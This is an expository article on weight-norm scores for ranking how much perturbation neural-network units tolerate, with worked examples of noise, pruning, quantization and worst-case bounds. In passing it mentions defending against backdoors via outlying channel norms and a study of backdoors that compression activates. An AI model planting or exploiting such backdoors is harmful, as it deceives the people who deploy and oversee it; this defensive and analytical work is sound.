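# Weight norms as a measure of how much perturbation the parts of a neural network tolerate

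## What the scores measure and what counts as a perturbation

A weight-norm score is a number computed from a trained neural network's weights alone, without running the network on any data. People use these scores to rank the parts of a network, or "units", by how much disturbance each can take before the output changes. A unit may be a single neuron, a channel of a convolutional network (one small filter that slides across an image), a layer or a block of layers. The scores take very little computation. It is harder to tell whether they rank the units correctly, partly because people who use the same score often have different disturbances in mind.

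The alternative is to measure the damage directly, which takes a lot of computation. *When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) points out that testing a network against failing neurons requires trying every combination of failures on every possible input, which is infeasible for any network of useful size. It instead derives a bound from the network's structure and weights. For large language models, *Beyond Outliers* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that a ranking based on sample text requires heavy computation and may fit the sample too closely.

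People want the ranking for several jobs. Zhang and colleagues use theirs to choose bit widths: the layers they rank as most sensitive keep 4 bits per weight and the others get 2. Other engineers want to know which weights deserve protection in memory, where a fault or an attacker can flip a stored bit. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) uses a data-free score to pick out the few sign bits worth guarding with error-correcting codes. In *SANAI* (2026), which concerns the same problem, the damage to the image classifier ResNet-18 sat in the top 1% of weights, and extending protection to the next 8% doubled the overhead for no gain. Defenders against backdoors look for channels whose norms stand out. And some people have noise to place, because they run the network on imprecise analog chips or because they add noise on purpose to protect the privacy of training data.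 (The privacy literature has its own use of the word "sensitivity". In *Rethinking Layer-wise Gaussian Noise Injection* (2025), which divides such noise among layers, it concerns gradients and has nothing to do with weight norms.)

### Networks, norms and scores

A feedforward network alternates between multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and applying a simple function, the activation function, to each number in the result. The most common activation function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces a score for each class or, in a language model, for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next.

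Each row of a weight matrix holds one neuron's input weights. The neuron multiplies each input by the matching weight and adds the products to get its pre-activation value. Each column holds the weights applied to the output of one neuron in the previous layer.

A norm measures the size of a vector or matrix. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares, and the Frobenius norm applies the same formula to all entries of a matrix. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen any input. For a matrix W, it equals the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W multiplied by its own transpose. For a layer of two neurons with rows (3, 4) and (0, 6), that eigenvalue is 55.12.

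| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm of the first neuron | 3 + 4 | 7 |
| L1 norm of the second neuron | 0 + 6 | 6 |
| L2 norm of the first neuron | √(9 + 16) | 5 |
| L2 norm of the second neuron | √(0 + 36) | 6 |
| Frobenius norm of the layer | √(9 + 16 + 0 + 36) | 7.81 |
| Spectral norm of the layer | √55.12 | 7.42 |

The first neuron has the larger L1 norm, but the second has the larger L2 norm because its weight is concentrated in one connection and squaring makes large weights count for more. Any reference to "the neuron with the largest norm" therefore needs to specify which norm.

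A neuron's incoming norm is the norm of its row, and its outgoing norm is the norm of its column in the next layer's matrix. In the example, the columns are (3, 0) and (4, 6), so the two neurons in the previous layer have outgoing L1 norms of 3 and 10. The maximum neuron norm is the largest incoming norm in a layer. Here it is 7 by L1, so if every input is off by at most 0.1, no neuron's sum can be off by more than 0.7. Numerical analysts call this maximum L1 norm the infinity norm, and Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) write the same quantity as the (1,∞) norm of the transposed matrix in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*. A layer norm is any norm of the whole matrix. The product of layer norms multiplies these across layers and limits how much an error can grow as it passes through them, as the next section shows. If a layer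 with maximum neuron norm 2 follows the example layer, an error can grow at most 14-fold across the two.

### Ways to disturb the weights

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) perturbed the Pythia language models in several ways and give formulas for two of them. Absolute noise replaces each weight w by w + σN, where N is a random draw from the standard normal distribution and σ sets the size of the noise. Relative noise replaces it by w + wσN. With σ at 0.1, absolute noise changes a weight of 6 and a weight of 0 by about 0.1 each, while relative noise changes the 6 by about 0.6 and leaves the 0 unchanged. Other experimenters scale the noise to the norm of a whole row or layer, so a weight of 0 changes too.

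The same distinction applies to noise on the values that neurons pass along, where the two kinds are called additive and multiplicative, and studies disagree about which does more harm. *Internal noise in deep neural networks* reports less harm from multiplicative noise than from additive noise of the same intensity, whereas Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022), in *Walking Noise*, found the reverse when they injected noise after every layer at once. Their networks were trained with the noise and could learn larger weights that made additive noise small relative to the signal, which may explain much of the disagreement. Intensities are also hard to compare across the two kinds, because a σ of 1 means one unit of value for additive noise and 100% of the value for multiplicative noise.

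Tsai and colleagues use a worst-case perturbation instead of a random one. They let every weight in a layer change by at most ε and take up to 200 gradient steps to search for the combination of changes that does the most harm.

Removal sets weights to zero, so the size of the perturbation is the norm of the removed weights. It matters whether single weights or whole neurons are removed. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, zero single weights, which cuts one connection at a time. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's crashed neuron outputs nothing, which has the same effect as zeroing a whole column of the next weight matrix.

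Rounding differs from the other perturbations because the possible error depends on the largest weight in the channel. In the scheme that *SANAI* describes, each output channel gets its own grid of permitted values, and the step of the grid is the channel's largest weight divided by 2^(b−1) − 1, where b is the number of bits. At 4 bits the divisor is 7. The neuron (3, 4) then has a step of 0.57, and its weight 3 rounds to 2.86. The neuron (0, 6) has a coarser step of 0.86, though both its weights happen to fall on the grid. A tiny weight therefore gets a coarse grid if another weight in its channel is huge.

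Sensitivity is how much a perturbation of a stated kind and size changes the output or the loss (the error measure that training reduces). For noise, this has to be an average over many draws. *A Theory of Random Graph Shift in Truncated-Spectrum vRKHS* (2026), for example, perturbs one layer at a time in eight random directions and averages the absolute change in loss, so that increases and decreases do not cancel. For a worst-case perturbation, sensitivity is the largest change that any permitted perturbation causes, or in practice the largest that the search found. Removal and rounding need only one comparison, before and after.

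Tolerance scores instead fix the amount of damage and measure how much perturbation it takes to cause it. Urdshals and colleagues record the σ at which the loss has risen by a set amount, usually 0.5. Borras and colleagues use the noise level at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its best value to chance. The terms can also be confusing, because *One Neuron to Fool Them All* (2020) defines a neuron's "sensitivity" as the smallest change in its output that flips the prediction, so a high "sensitivity" in that paper means high tolerance.

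### From a changed weight to a changed answer

Noise on weights and noise on values are closer relatives than they look. Labatie (2018), in *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks*, notes that changing a layer's matrix by ΔW has the same effect as adding ΔW·x to the layer's pre-activation values, where x is the layer's input. From there the chain rule of calculus carries the disturbance to the output, as *Residual networks classify inputs based on their neural transient dynamics* (2021) does layer by layer for one kind of network. The matrix that does the carrying is the downstream Jacobian, J: it holds the derivative of every output with respect to every pre-activation value of the layer. For small changes,

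change in output ≈ J · ΔW · x.

The layer's own matrix W affects this formula only by helping determine which ReLUs are active, which weakens the case for ranking layers by their own norms. W enters directly only when the perturbation scales with it, as it does under relative noise and removal.

When the example layer receives the input (2, 1), its two sums are 10 and 6, and ReLU passes both. Suppose the next layer combines them into a single score with weights 0.1 and 2, so that J is (0.1, 2). If every weight in the example layer can move by up to 0.1, each neuron's sum can shift by up to 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, whatever the neuron's norm. That shift changes the score by at most 0.03 through the first neuron and at most 0.6 through the second. The twentyfold difference comes entirely from the outgoing weights. J also depends on the data. If an input makes the second neuron's sum negative, ReLU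 outputs zero and the neuron's entry in J becomes zero.

Whether a drop of 0.6 matters depends on the margin, which is the gap between the score of the predicted class or token and that of its nearest rival. If the example score belongs to the predicted class, the drop changes the answer when the margin is 0.5 but not when it is 5. The effect of any disturbance therefore depends on how large it is when it enters (ΔW·x), how strongly the rest of the network passes it on (J), and how much change the task can bear (the margin). A norm score does not include the margin and captures the other two only in part.

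### Errors in the input and errors in the weights

A neuron's incoming norm does matter when the error is in its inputs. If each input to the example layer is off by up to 0.1, the first neuron's sum can be off by 0.7 and the second's by 0.6. *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) derives bounds for both kinds of error. The layer's output error is at most ε times the maximum neuron norm when each input is off by up to ε, and at most ε times the L1 norm of the layer's input when each weight is off by up to ε.

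A network can have one of these properties without the other. In the same paper, small classifiers of handwritten digits that had been trained to resist adversarial changes to the image were still fragile when the attacker changed the weights, in some cases more fragile than ordinary networks. *Large Deviation Analysis of Function Sensitivity in Random Deep Neural Networks* (2019) tests the two separately by comparing a reference network with a copy that differs in either its weights or its inputs.

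Input sensitivity can refer to changes in the unit's own input or in the network's input. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* (2022) measures the largest change in a unit's activation that any image change of limited size can cause. That depends on every layer between the image and the unit, whereas the norm of the unit's incoming weights describes only the last step, from the unit's own inputs to its activation.

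### What a large norm might mean

One interpretation of a large norm is that the layer amplifies errors and is therefore fragile. The perturbation here is an error in the layer's input, which the layer can enlarge by at most a factor of its norm. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues, 2023) uses this bound to estimate how many bits of precision a network needs. Because a layer that enlarges errors may also enlarge the signal, the paper studies the output error as a fraction of the output, divided by the input error as a fraction of the input.

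On the opposite reading, a large norm marks a tolerant unit, because noise of a fixed size is small relative to large weights. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) adds noise of one size to every weight and finds accuracy near chance once the noise is well above the typical spread of the weights. Training can reduce the relative effect of noise by enlarging the weights. Borras and colleagues trained the small image classifier LeNet-5 with additive noise and compared it with copies whose weights they had confined to the range from −1 to 1. With batch normalization, a step that rescales each layer's values to a standard spread, the unconfined weights were on average 13 to 51 times as large; without it, the ratio was between 0.6 and 1.7. This reading measures the size of a disturbance relative to what it disturbs, and it assumes a fixed noise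 level. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) notes that without noise inside the network, training could shrink a unit's weights by any factor and compensate with larger weights downstream, so their size would mean nothing.

Both readings can be true of one network. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) reports that, on simulated analog hardware, rounding with constant scaling factors made networks more robust to noise. It also reports that large factors reduced accuracy, especially in deeper networks, because errors grow from layer to layer.

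People who prune networks tend to assume that large weights are important and should be kept. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui similarly call the neurons with the highest weights "key neurons", the ones an adversary would remove first. Here the norm is used to estimate how much the network loses when a unit is removed. A large norm again counts as a sign of fragility, but this is because removing a large weight is itself a large disturbance, which has nothing to do with amplification. Chen and colleagues raise a similar caution about their own tests with proportional changes, which by construction change the largest weights most, so some of the damage reflects the design of the test.

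Each of these readings is correct for the kind of perturbation it concerns. A claim that high-norm units are robust (or fragile) is therefore incomplete unless it includes the kind of perturbation.

To check a score, the experimenter disturbs the units one at a time, ranks them by the resulting damage, and compares that ranking with the score's. The usual summary is a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for a reversed order through 0 for no relation to 1 for the same order. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to positions in the ranking. Kendall's is the share of pairs of units that the two rankings order alike minus the share they order differently. If the score ranks three units A, B, C and the measurement ranks them A, C, B, two of the three pairs agree, so Kendall's coefficient is 1/3; Spearman's is 1/2. The sign matters as much as the size. The correlation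 between norm and sensitivity should be negative if large norms drown out noise and positive if they amplify it.

A rank correlation covers the whole list, but an engineer with error-correcting codes for only 1% of the weights needs to know just the top of it. Chen and colleagues therefore measure how much the tops of the two rankings overlap. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, only slightly more than a quarter of the top tenth by weight size also belonged to the top tenth by accuracy lost on removal, compared with about a tenth expected for unrelated rankings. They warn that the removal ranking gets noisy in large networks, because deleting one weight among millions barely changes the accuracy.

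## Worst-case bounds that justify norm scores

The case for norm scores rests on a few theorems that bound the damage a perturbation can do. The norms of the weight matrices appear as factors in these bounds. The theorems support norm scores less than one might expect, because the relevant norms are often those of layers other than the perturbed one.

### How an error grows on its way to the output

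A small network shows where the product of norms comes from. It has three weight matrices, with ReLU after the first two, and receives the input (1, 2).

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| W2 | (1, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| W3 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The first layer passes (1, 2) on unchanged. In the second layer, the first neuron's sum is 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0, and the second neuron's sum is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. W3 copies these values to the output, so class 1 scores 0, class 2 scores 1.5, and the margin is 1.5.

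Suppose every weight in the first layer changes by up to ε = 0.01. Each neuron multiplies its weights by the inputs 1 and 2, so its sum can change by at most 0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.03. In general, the limit is ε times the L1 norm of the layer's input, regardless of the norm of the neuron's weights.

ReLU cannot enlarge this error, because two numbers that differ by 0.03 before it differ by at most 0.03 after it. In the next layer, each neuron multiplies incoming errors of up to 0.03 by its weights and adds the results. At worst, these all have the same sign and add up to 0.03 times the neuron's incoming L1 norm, which is 2 for the first neuron and 1 for the second. The bound must cover both neurons, so it uses the maximum neuron norm, 2, which gives 0.06. Each further hidden layer would multiply the bound by its own maximum neuron norm.

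The last step converts these errors into a change in the margin. The margin is the difference between two scores, so an error in a hidden neuron changes it by that error times the difference between the neuron's two output weights. The absolute differences sum to |1 − 0| + |0 − 1| = 2, which is the L1 distance between the two output rows. The margin can therefore change by at most 0.06 × 2 = 0.12.

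Tsai and colleagues prove the general version as their Theorem 1. If each weight of a hidden layer N moves by at most ε, then

change in margin ≤ ε × (L1 norm of layer N's input) × (product of the maximum neuron norms of the hidden layers after N) × (L1 distance between the two classes' output rows).

This holds for any pair of classes and for any activation function that, like ReLU, is non-negative, never decreases and never stretches differences.

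The formula does not include layer N's own norm, so multiplying all of that layer's weights by ten would leave the bound unchanged. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the margin would also grow tenfold, so the layer would tolerate a larger ε. A large maximum neuron norm in one layer can amplify errors from earlier layers, so the theorem does not justify ranking layers by their own maximum neuron norm.

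The output layer needs a separate formula because no layer follows it. Each of the two output rows can shift its score by up to ε times the L1 norm of the layer's input. The shifts can go in opposite directions, so the difference between the scores can change by up to twice that amount. The results for the example network are as follows.

| Perturbed layer | L1 norm of its input | Later factors | Bound | True worst change |
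|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 × 2 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 (two scores, opposite shifts) | 0.03 | 0.03 |

### Why a valid bound can rank the layers wrongly

The true figures can be checked by hand. The first neuron of the second layer has a sum of −1, so errors of a few hundredths leave it switched off, and only the second neuron passes anything on. Changes in layer 1 can move the second neuron's sum by 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.03, and changes in layer 2 can move it by 0.01 × (1 + 2) = 0.03. Changes in layer 3 can move each of the two scores by 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.015, for a total of 0.03.

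So the bound makes layer 1 look four times as sensitive as layer 3 when the two are equally sensitive. The layer 1 bound is too large by a factor of two because it uses the norm of a neuron that is off, and by another factor of two because the output step includes an error in both hidden neurons when only one is on. Only the second factor applies to the layer 2 bound, and neither applies to the layer 3 bound.

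Changing the second row of W2 to (0.25, 0.25) turns this false difference between the layers into a wrong ranking. The bounds for layers 1 and 2 stay at 0.12 and 0.06, because the neuron that is off still has the largest norm, but the true worst changes become 0.015 and 0.03. The bounds make layer 1 look twice as sensitive as layer 2, when it is half as sensitive.

The inequality is correct, but an upper bound guarantees only that the true value is no higher. Two upper bounds are sure to rank two layers correctly only if they overestimate by similar factors, and the proof doesn't ensure this. Products of norms also tend to exaggerate the sensitivity of early layers, because bounding an error that starts there takes more inequalities, and each one can add slack but never remove it.

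Tsai and colleagues describe a case in which the bound for a three-layer network is tight: all rows of the middle matrix have the same L1 norm, all output weights are positive, and one class's output weights are larger than the other's in every position. Training does not particularly favor these conditions. Random errors also tend to cancel, and summing over the separate paths through the network, instead of taking one maximum per layer, lowers the bound for layer 1 from 0.12 to 0.09.

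The formula is also not yet a norm score, because the L1 norm of a layer's input depends on the data. Tsai and colleagues use a looser version of the bound to analyze how well a network does on new data. In it, they replace the layer input's norm with a larger quantity, the L1 norm of the network's own input multiplied by the largest outgoing L1 norm in each earlier layer. Apart from ε and the network's input, the looser bound is a product of the norms of every layer except N.

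This replacement changes the ranking again, though the network and the perturbation are the same. Both outgoing norms in W2 are 1.5, so the input to layer 3 could have an L1 norm of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, but its actual norm is 1.5. The bound for layer 3 rises from 0.03 to 0.09, which moves it from last place to second, while the bounds for layers 1 and 2 stay at 0.12 and 0.06.

When several layers change at once, their contributions add up. Tsai and colleagues' Theorem 2 computes each layer's input as if the earlier perturbations had enlarged it as much as possible. With all three example layers perturbed, the bound on the change in the margin is 0.212, but the margin can actually change by at most 0.092.

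Even a loose bound can guarantee that small perturbations won't change the network's answer. The bound for layer 1 is 12ε and the margin is 1.5, so perturbing each weight in that layer by less than 0.125 cannot change the answer for this input.

A bound can also serve as a training target. Tsai and colleagues trained four-layer classifiers of handwritten digits with two extra penalties, one on the bound and one on the layers' norms. They then attacked the weights at a range of strengths and measured the area under the curve of accuracy against attack strength. With the best combination of penalties, the area was about twice that from ordinary training. This is good evidence that lowering the bound helps a network as a whole tolerate weight perturbations, but it does not test whether the bound correctly ranks the layers by how much perturbation they tolerate.

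### How many neurons can fail

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui derive a bound for neurons that stop working. Their network approximates a target function with an output error of at most ε′, and its users can accept an output error of up to ε. The activation function is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with values between 0 and 1.

With a single hidden layer the argument is short. When a neuron crashes, the output loses that neuron's value times its outgoing weight. The value is at most 1, so the loss is at most w_m, the largest outgoing weight in absolute terms. The network can afford to lose ε − ε′ in total and therefore survives any set of crashes up to

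number of crashes ≤ (ε − ε′) / w_m.

If users accept an error of up to 0.1, the intact network's error is at most 0.04, and the largest outgoing weight is 0.02, then any three neurons can fail without the error exceeding the accepted limit. The theorem doesn't depend on incoming weights, so it supports a score based on a neuron's outgoing weights.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call the bound "tight" in the sense that exceeding it breaks the accuracy requirement in the worst case. In their proof, an adversary removes the neurons with the largest weights and chooses an input for which those neurons output nearly 1. The lost contributions all have the same sign, and losing them increases an error that was already nearly ε′. The proof assumes that such an input and such a set of neurons exist, but a particular trained network may not have them.

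Suppose one neuron in the example has an outgoing weight of 0.02 and all the others have 0.001. The formula still guarantees that the network survives only three crashes, but it would survive any 41, because 0.02 + 40 × 0.001 = 0.06. The bound is tight in the sense that w_m alone cannot give a better guarantee, but the guarantee can be far below the number of crashes a given network survives.

For deeper networks the paper also covers neurons that send arbitrary values, which it calls Byzantine failures, after the term in distributed computing. If there is no limit on the values, no network can tolerate even one such neuron, so El Mhamdi and Guerraoui assume a maximum value C. They then define a quantity called Forward Error Propagation, which adds up the damage from failures in each layer. The contribution of a layer is

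C × (failed neurons in the layer) × (largest weight into the next layer) × (a growth factor for each later hidden layer).

The growth factor of a later layer is K × (working neurons in that layer) × (largest weight leaving it), where K is the steepest slope of the activation function. The network tolerates the failures if the total is at most ε − ε′. For ordinary crashes, C is 1, the largest value a sigmoid neuron can send.

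Early failures are worse than late ones when the growth factors exceed 1. A standard sigmoid has a maximum slope of K = 1/4. If the next layer has ten working neurons and its largest outgoing weight is 0.5, the factor is 1/4 × 10 × 0.5 = 1.25, and the error can grow. With four working neurons, the factor is 0.5 and the error shrinks. A flatter activation function and smaller weights both lower the total, but El Mhamdi and Guerraoui describe a trade-off between robustness and ease of learning.

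Multiplying the number of neurons by the largest weight gives a cruder version of the maximum neuron norm, since it treats every weight as if it were the largest. For a neuron with 1,000 incoming weights, where one is 1 and the rest are 0.01, the L1 norm is 10.99 and the product is 1,000. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui use a variant of the theorem, with a small error at every neuron instead of failures, to estimate the effect of low-precision hardware.

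### How a layer's own norm enters

If perturbations are relative, so that each weight can change by at most a fraction r of its value, a neuron's sum can change by at most r times the L1 norm of its incoming weights times the largest entry of the layer's input. The bound for the layer then includes its maximum neuron norm, but only because larger weights are perturbed more.

With r at 1%, the bounds for the three example layers are 0.08, 0.08 and 0.03. The true worst change is 0.015 for every layer, or 1% of the winning score. Using a relative measure makes the layer's own norm relevant, but it doesn't improve the ranking.

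Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, use relative changes and spectral norms. Their aim was to explain why a trained network also does well on data it has not seen, and their argument needs a limit on how much the output moves when someone shakes all the weights. Their lemma covers a ReLU network with d layers and requires that the change U in each layer have a spectral norm of at most 1/d of the norm of that layer's matrix W. It then gives

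length of the output change ≤ e × (maximum length of the input) × (product of all layers' spectral norms) × (sum over layers of ‖U‖ / ‖W‖),

where e is the constant 2.718 and the double bars stand for the spectral norm.

The proof bounds the error one layer at a time. At each layer, the existing error grows by a factor of at most ‖W‖ + ‖U‖, and the layer adds a new error of at most ‖U‖ times the length of the signal that reaches it. That length is at most the input's length times the product of the earlier layers' spectral norms. The condition that ‖U‖ is at most ‖W‖/d limits each growth factor to (1 + 1/d) × ‖W‖, and the product of d factors of (1 + 1/d) is less than e. This condition is stricter for deeper networks, and with 50 layers, no layer may change by more than 2% of its spectral norm.

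The lemma's implications for an individual layer depend on how one measures the perturbation. If ‖U‖ is the same for every layer, the layer's own norm cancels, leaving the product of the other layers' norms, as in Tsai and colleagues' theorem. If the ratio ‖U‖ / ‖W‖ is the same for every layer, nothing cancels and every layer gets the same bound. The product of layer norms can therefore be informative about a network as a whole and may help to compare two networks, but it cannot rank the layers within one network under equal relative perturbations.

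In the example network, the spectral norms are 1, √2 and 1, and a change of 0.01 per weight has a spectral norm of at most 0.02. The lemma limits the output change to 0.172 for layer 1, 0.122 for layer 2 and 0.172 for layer 3, so the layer with the largest norm gets the lowest bound. The lemma and the L1 formula are both correct, but they rank the layers differently for the same perturbation. The L1 formula ordered them 1, 2, 3, whereas the lemma gives layers 1 and 3 the same bound, above that of layer 2. The lemma limits the length of the whole output change, and the L1 formula limits the change in the margin.

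Neyshabur and colleagues point out that the product need not grow very large with depth if the spectral norms are close to 1. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes the lemma as essential to the tight bounds that followed and lists extensions to adversarial settings and graph neural networks, but then questions whether such proofs need it.

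Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, came to relative changes from a different direction. A training step is itself a perturbation of the weights, and they wanted to know how large a step a network can take safely. They begin with a "network" that multiplies its input by two numbers, a and b. If both numbers grow by 10%, the output grows by 1.1 × 1.1 − 1 = 21%. Their Theorem 1 extends this to full networks:

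relative output change ≤ (a constant for the network) × [(1 + relative change of layer 1) × … × (1 + relative change of layer L) − 1],

where the relative change of a layer is the Frobenius norm of the change divided by the Frobenius norm of the layer. Neyshabur and colleagues' lemma adds up the relative changes, which is accurate only when they are small. Multiplying them also captures how changes in different layers compound. At 10% per layer, the bracket comes to 0.21 for two layers and about 3.6 for sixteen.

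Bernstein and colleagues checked this on 2-layer and 16-layer classifiers of handwritten digits. They moved every layer along its gradient by the same relative amount and recorded the loss and the change in the gradient. Both grew roughly exponentially with the size of the move in the 16-layer network, but the effect was much milder in the 2-layer one.

The constant in front of the bracket can be too large for the bound to give a usable number. It depends on how unevenly the weight matrices and the activation function treat different signals. A matrix's condition number measures this unevenness as the ratio between the most and the least the matrix can stretch an input. If the matrices have condition numbers of at most 2 and the activation function is a leaky ReLU that multiplies negative values by 0.1, the constant is a factor of 40 per layer, or 64,000 for three layers. The theorem does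 not cover ordinary ReLU, which can delete a signal completely.

Bernstein and colleagues therefore drop the constant and assume that the bracket alone limits the relative change in the gradient of the loss. They call this assumption "deep relative trust" and present it as a model, not a theorem. Under this assumption, the same relative change has the same effect in any layer. If noise of a fixed absolute size is added to layers of the same shape, the layer with the smallest norm undergoes the largest relative change and should be the most fragile. A large norm is then a sign that a whole layer tolerates perturbation. This interpretation relies on the matrices scaling all directions by about the same factor, and W2 in the example, with a condition number of 2, already departs from that.

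### The smallest change that flips the answer

All the bounds so far limit the damage from a given perturbation. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, instead compute the smallest perturbation of one layer that causes a given amount of damage. They developed the theory partly to study backdoors that compression activates, but it applies to weight changes in general.

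For a single input the result is simple. Suppose layer N receives the vector z, and the output will change as required if the layer's pre-activation values move by m. The weight change ΔW must then satisfy ΔW · z = m. Many matrices do, and the smallest of them by Frobenius norm has the size

smallest change = (length of m) / (length of z).

The numerator, which Evans and Tanner call the back-propagated margin, is what remains of the output margin after tracing it back through the later layers. The denominator is the strength of the signal that reaches the layer. For several inputs at once, a matrix operation called the pseudoinverse replaces the division. The layer's own weights matter only because they set the values where the move starts. The numerator and denominator both require data, so no norm score contains either.

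The formula is exact only if the later layers are locally invertible, so that m can be worked out from the desired output. ReLU generally breaks this condition because it discards negative values, although the theorem still holds where all the relevant values stay positive. The result also concerns one specified output. If any wrong output will do, a different one might take a smaller change.

Evans and Tanner tested the formula on a five-layer leaky ReLU network that sorts points in a plane into four classes. They compared the predicted minimum change for each layer with the changes they found by retraining that layer alone, under a light or heavy penalty on the size of the change.

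| Layer | Predicted minimum | Light penalty | Heavy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566, flipped | 0.043, no flip |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654, flipped | 0.126, no flip |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264, flipped | 0.130, no flip |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.195, flipped | 0.110, flipped |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.406, flipped | 0.112, flipped |

No change below the predicted minimum flipped the answer, and in layers 4 and 5 retraining came within 7% of that minimum. The first layer tolerated a change about four times as large as the last layer did. A product of norms could easily give the opposite ranking, because it tends to exaggerate the sensitivity of early layers.

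For cases that the exact formula does not cover, Evans and Tanner offer a second result, which they call the margin-Lipschitz bound. Let L be the fastest rate at which the outputs can change per unit of weight change. Any perturbation that flips the answer must then have a size of at least

margin / (√2 × L).

This works for any architecture and for changes in several layers at once, but it is imprecise because it assumes that the perturbation points in the direction that the later layers amplify most. For a single layer, L can be the length of the layer's input times the spectral norms of the later layers.

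Both calculations are possible for the three-layer example. The division works despite the ReLUs because the network is small enough to find the nearest tie between the two classes by hand.

| Layer | Distance to the nearest tie | Length of the layer's input | Smallest change that removes the margin | Margin-Lipschitz lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.24 | 0.707 | 0.335 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.24 | 0.671 | 0.474 |
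| 3 | 1.06 | 1.50 | 0.707 | 0.707 |

The smallest change to layer 2 that produces a tie lowers the second neuron's sum from 1.5 to 0. The smallest change to layer 1 moves the values from (1, 2) to (1.5, 0.5), so that both neurons of the second layer output 1. This switches on the neuron that was off, so it can't be found by a calculation that holds the pattern of active neurons fixed. The lower bound is valid for every layer, but it makes layer 1 look about twice as fragile as layer 3, when the two are equally fragile.

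The margin-Lipschitz bound did better in Evans and Tanner's own experiment with a ten-layer network. They changed the label of one training point, retrained one layer at a time and measured how far its weights had to move. The bound closely followed the trend from layer to layer, though the retrained layers never quite reached the bound. Retraining layers 1 to k together required a smaller total change as k grew. The minimum change cannot rise when more layers are free to move, since the extra layers can stay as they are.

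However, this network was an easy case because it was linear, so none of its neurons could switch off. Evans and Tanner also used the spectral norm of the later matrices' product, which is never larger than the product of their separate norms and is often smaller, because stretching in one layer can cancel shrinking in another. This shortcut can fail when there are ReLUs between the matrices. For example, if one neuron computes ReLU(u), another computes ReLU(−u) and the output adds them, the result is |u|, which depends on u even though the product of the two weight matrices is zero.

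Evans and Tanner consider Tsai and colleagues' bounds far less precise than their own exact result, because those bounds assume the worst possible change in the layer. Large language models do not meet the conditions for exactness, so for Microsoft's Phi-2 Evans and Tanner replaced the inverse of the layers after the changed one with a linear approximation based on the downstream Jacobian. This approximation rated late layers, such as layer 30 of 32, as more sensitive than early ones, which matched the results of compressing the model by replacing a weight matrix with one of lower rank (fewer independent rows). The approximation suggested that they could reduce the rank from 2,560 to about 1,900 without changing the outputs on the samples they tried, while the margin-Lipschitz bound allowed a reduction only to about 2,100. They describe the approximation as a tool for sensitivity analysis,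 not a formal guarantee.

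## What theory predicts for random noise

Worst-case bounds assume the most damaging weight change of a given size. For small random noise, theory gives an estimate of the average effect instead of an upper limit.

### The average effect of noise on one layer

Suppose every weight in one layer receives independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ². A neuron multiplies the noise on each weight by the matching input and adds the results. Variances of independent terms add, so the error in the neuron's weighted sum has variance σ² times the squared length of the layer's input vector. Each neuron has its own weights, so the errors of different neurons are independent.

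The downstream Jacobian J carries these errors to the output. Each output changes by a weighted sum of the neurons' errors, and the weights are the entries in that output's row of J. Its variance is therefore the variance of one neuron's error times the sum of the squared entries in the row. Adding this up over all outputs gives

expected squared output change ≈ σ² × (squared length of the layer's input) × (squared Frobenius norm of J).

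If only one neuron's incoming weights are noisy, its column of J replaces the whole matrix:

expected squared output change ≈ σ² × (squared length of the layer's input) × (squared length of the neuron's column of J).

Under absolute noise, the formula includes a neuron's outgoing weights but not its incoming norm. The neuron's column of J is its outgoing weights multiplied by the Jacobian of everything after them, or zero if ReLU has switched the neuron off. Ranking neurons by outgoing L2 norm would be exactly right if the later layers stretched all directions equally and all neurons were active on the same inputs.

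When noise is relative to the size of the weights, a larger incoming norm makes a neuron more sensitive, as in the worst-case bounds for relative changes. If the noise on a neuron's weights has a standard deviation of r times their root mean square, σ² is r² times the squared incoming L2 norm, divided by the number of inputs.

In the three-layer example network, the first neuron of layer 2 is off, so J for layer 1 has the rows (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). The table gives the expected squared output change for absolute noise and for relative noise scaled either to the root mean square of the layer's weights or to each individual weight.

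| Layer | Squared length of input | Squared Frobenius norm of J | Absolute noise | Noise scaled to the layer | Noise scaled to each weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5σ² | 1.25r² | 1.25r² |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 5σ² | 3.13r² | 1.25r² |
| 3 | 2.25 | 2 | 4.5σ² | 2.25r² | 2.25r² |

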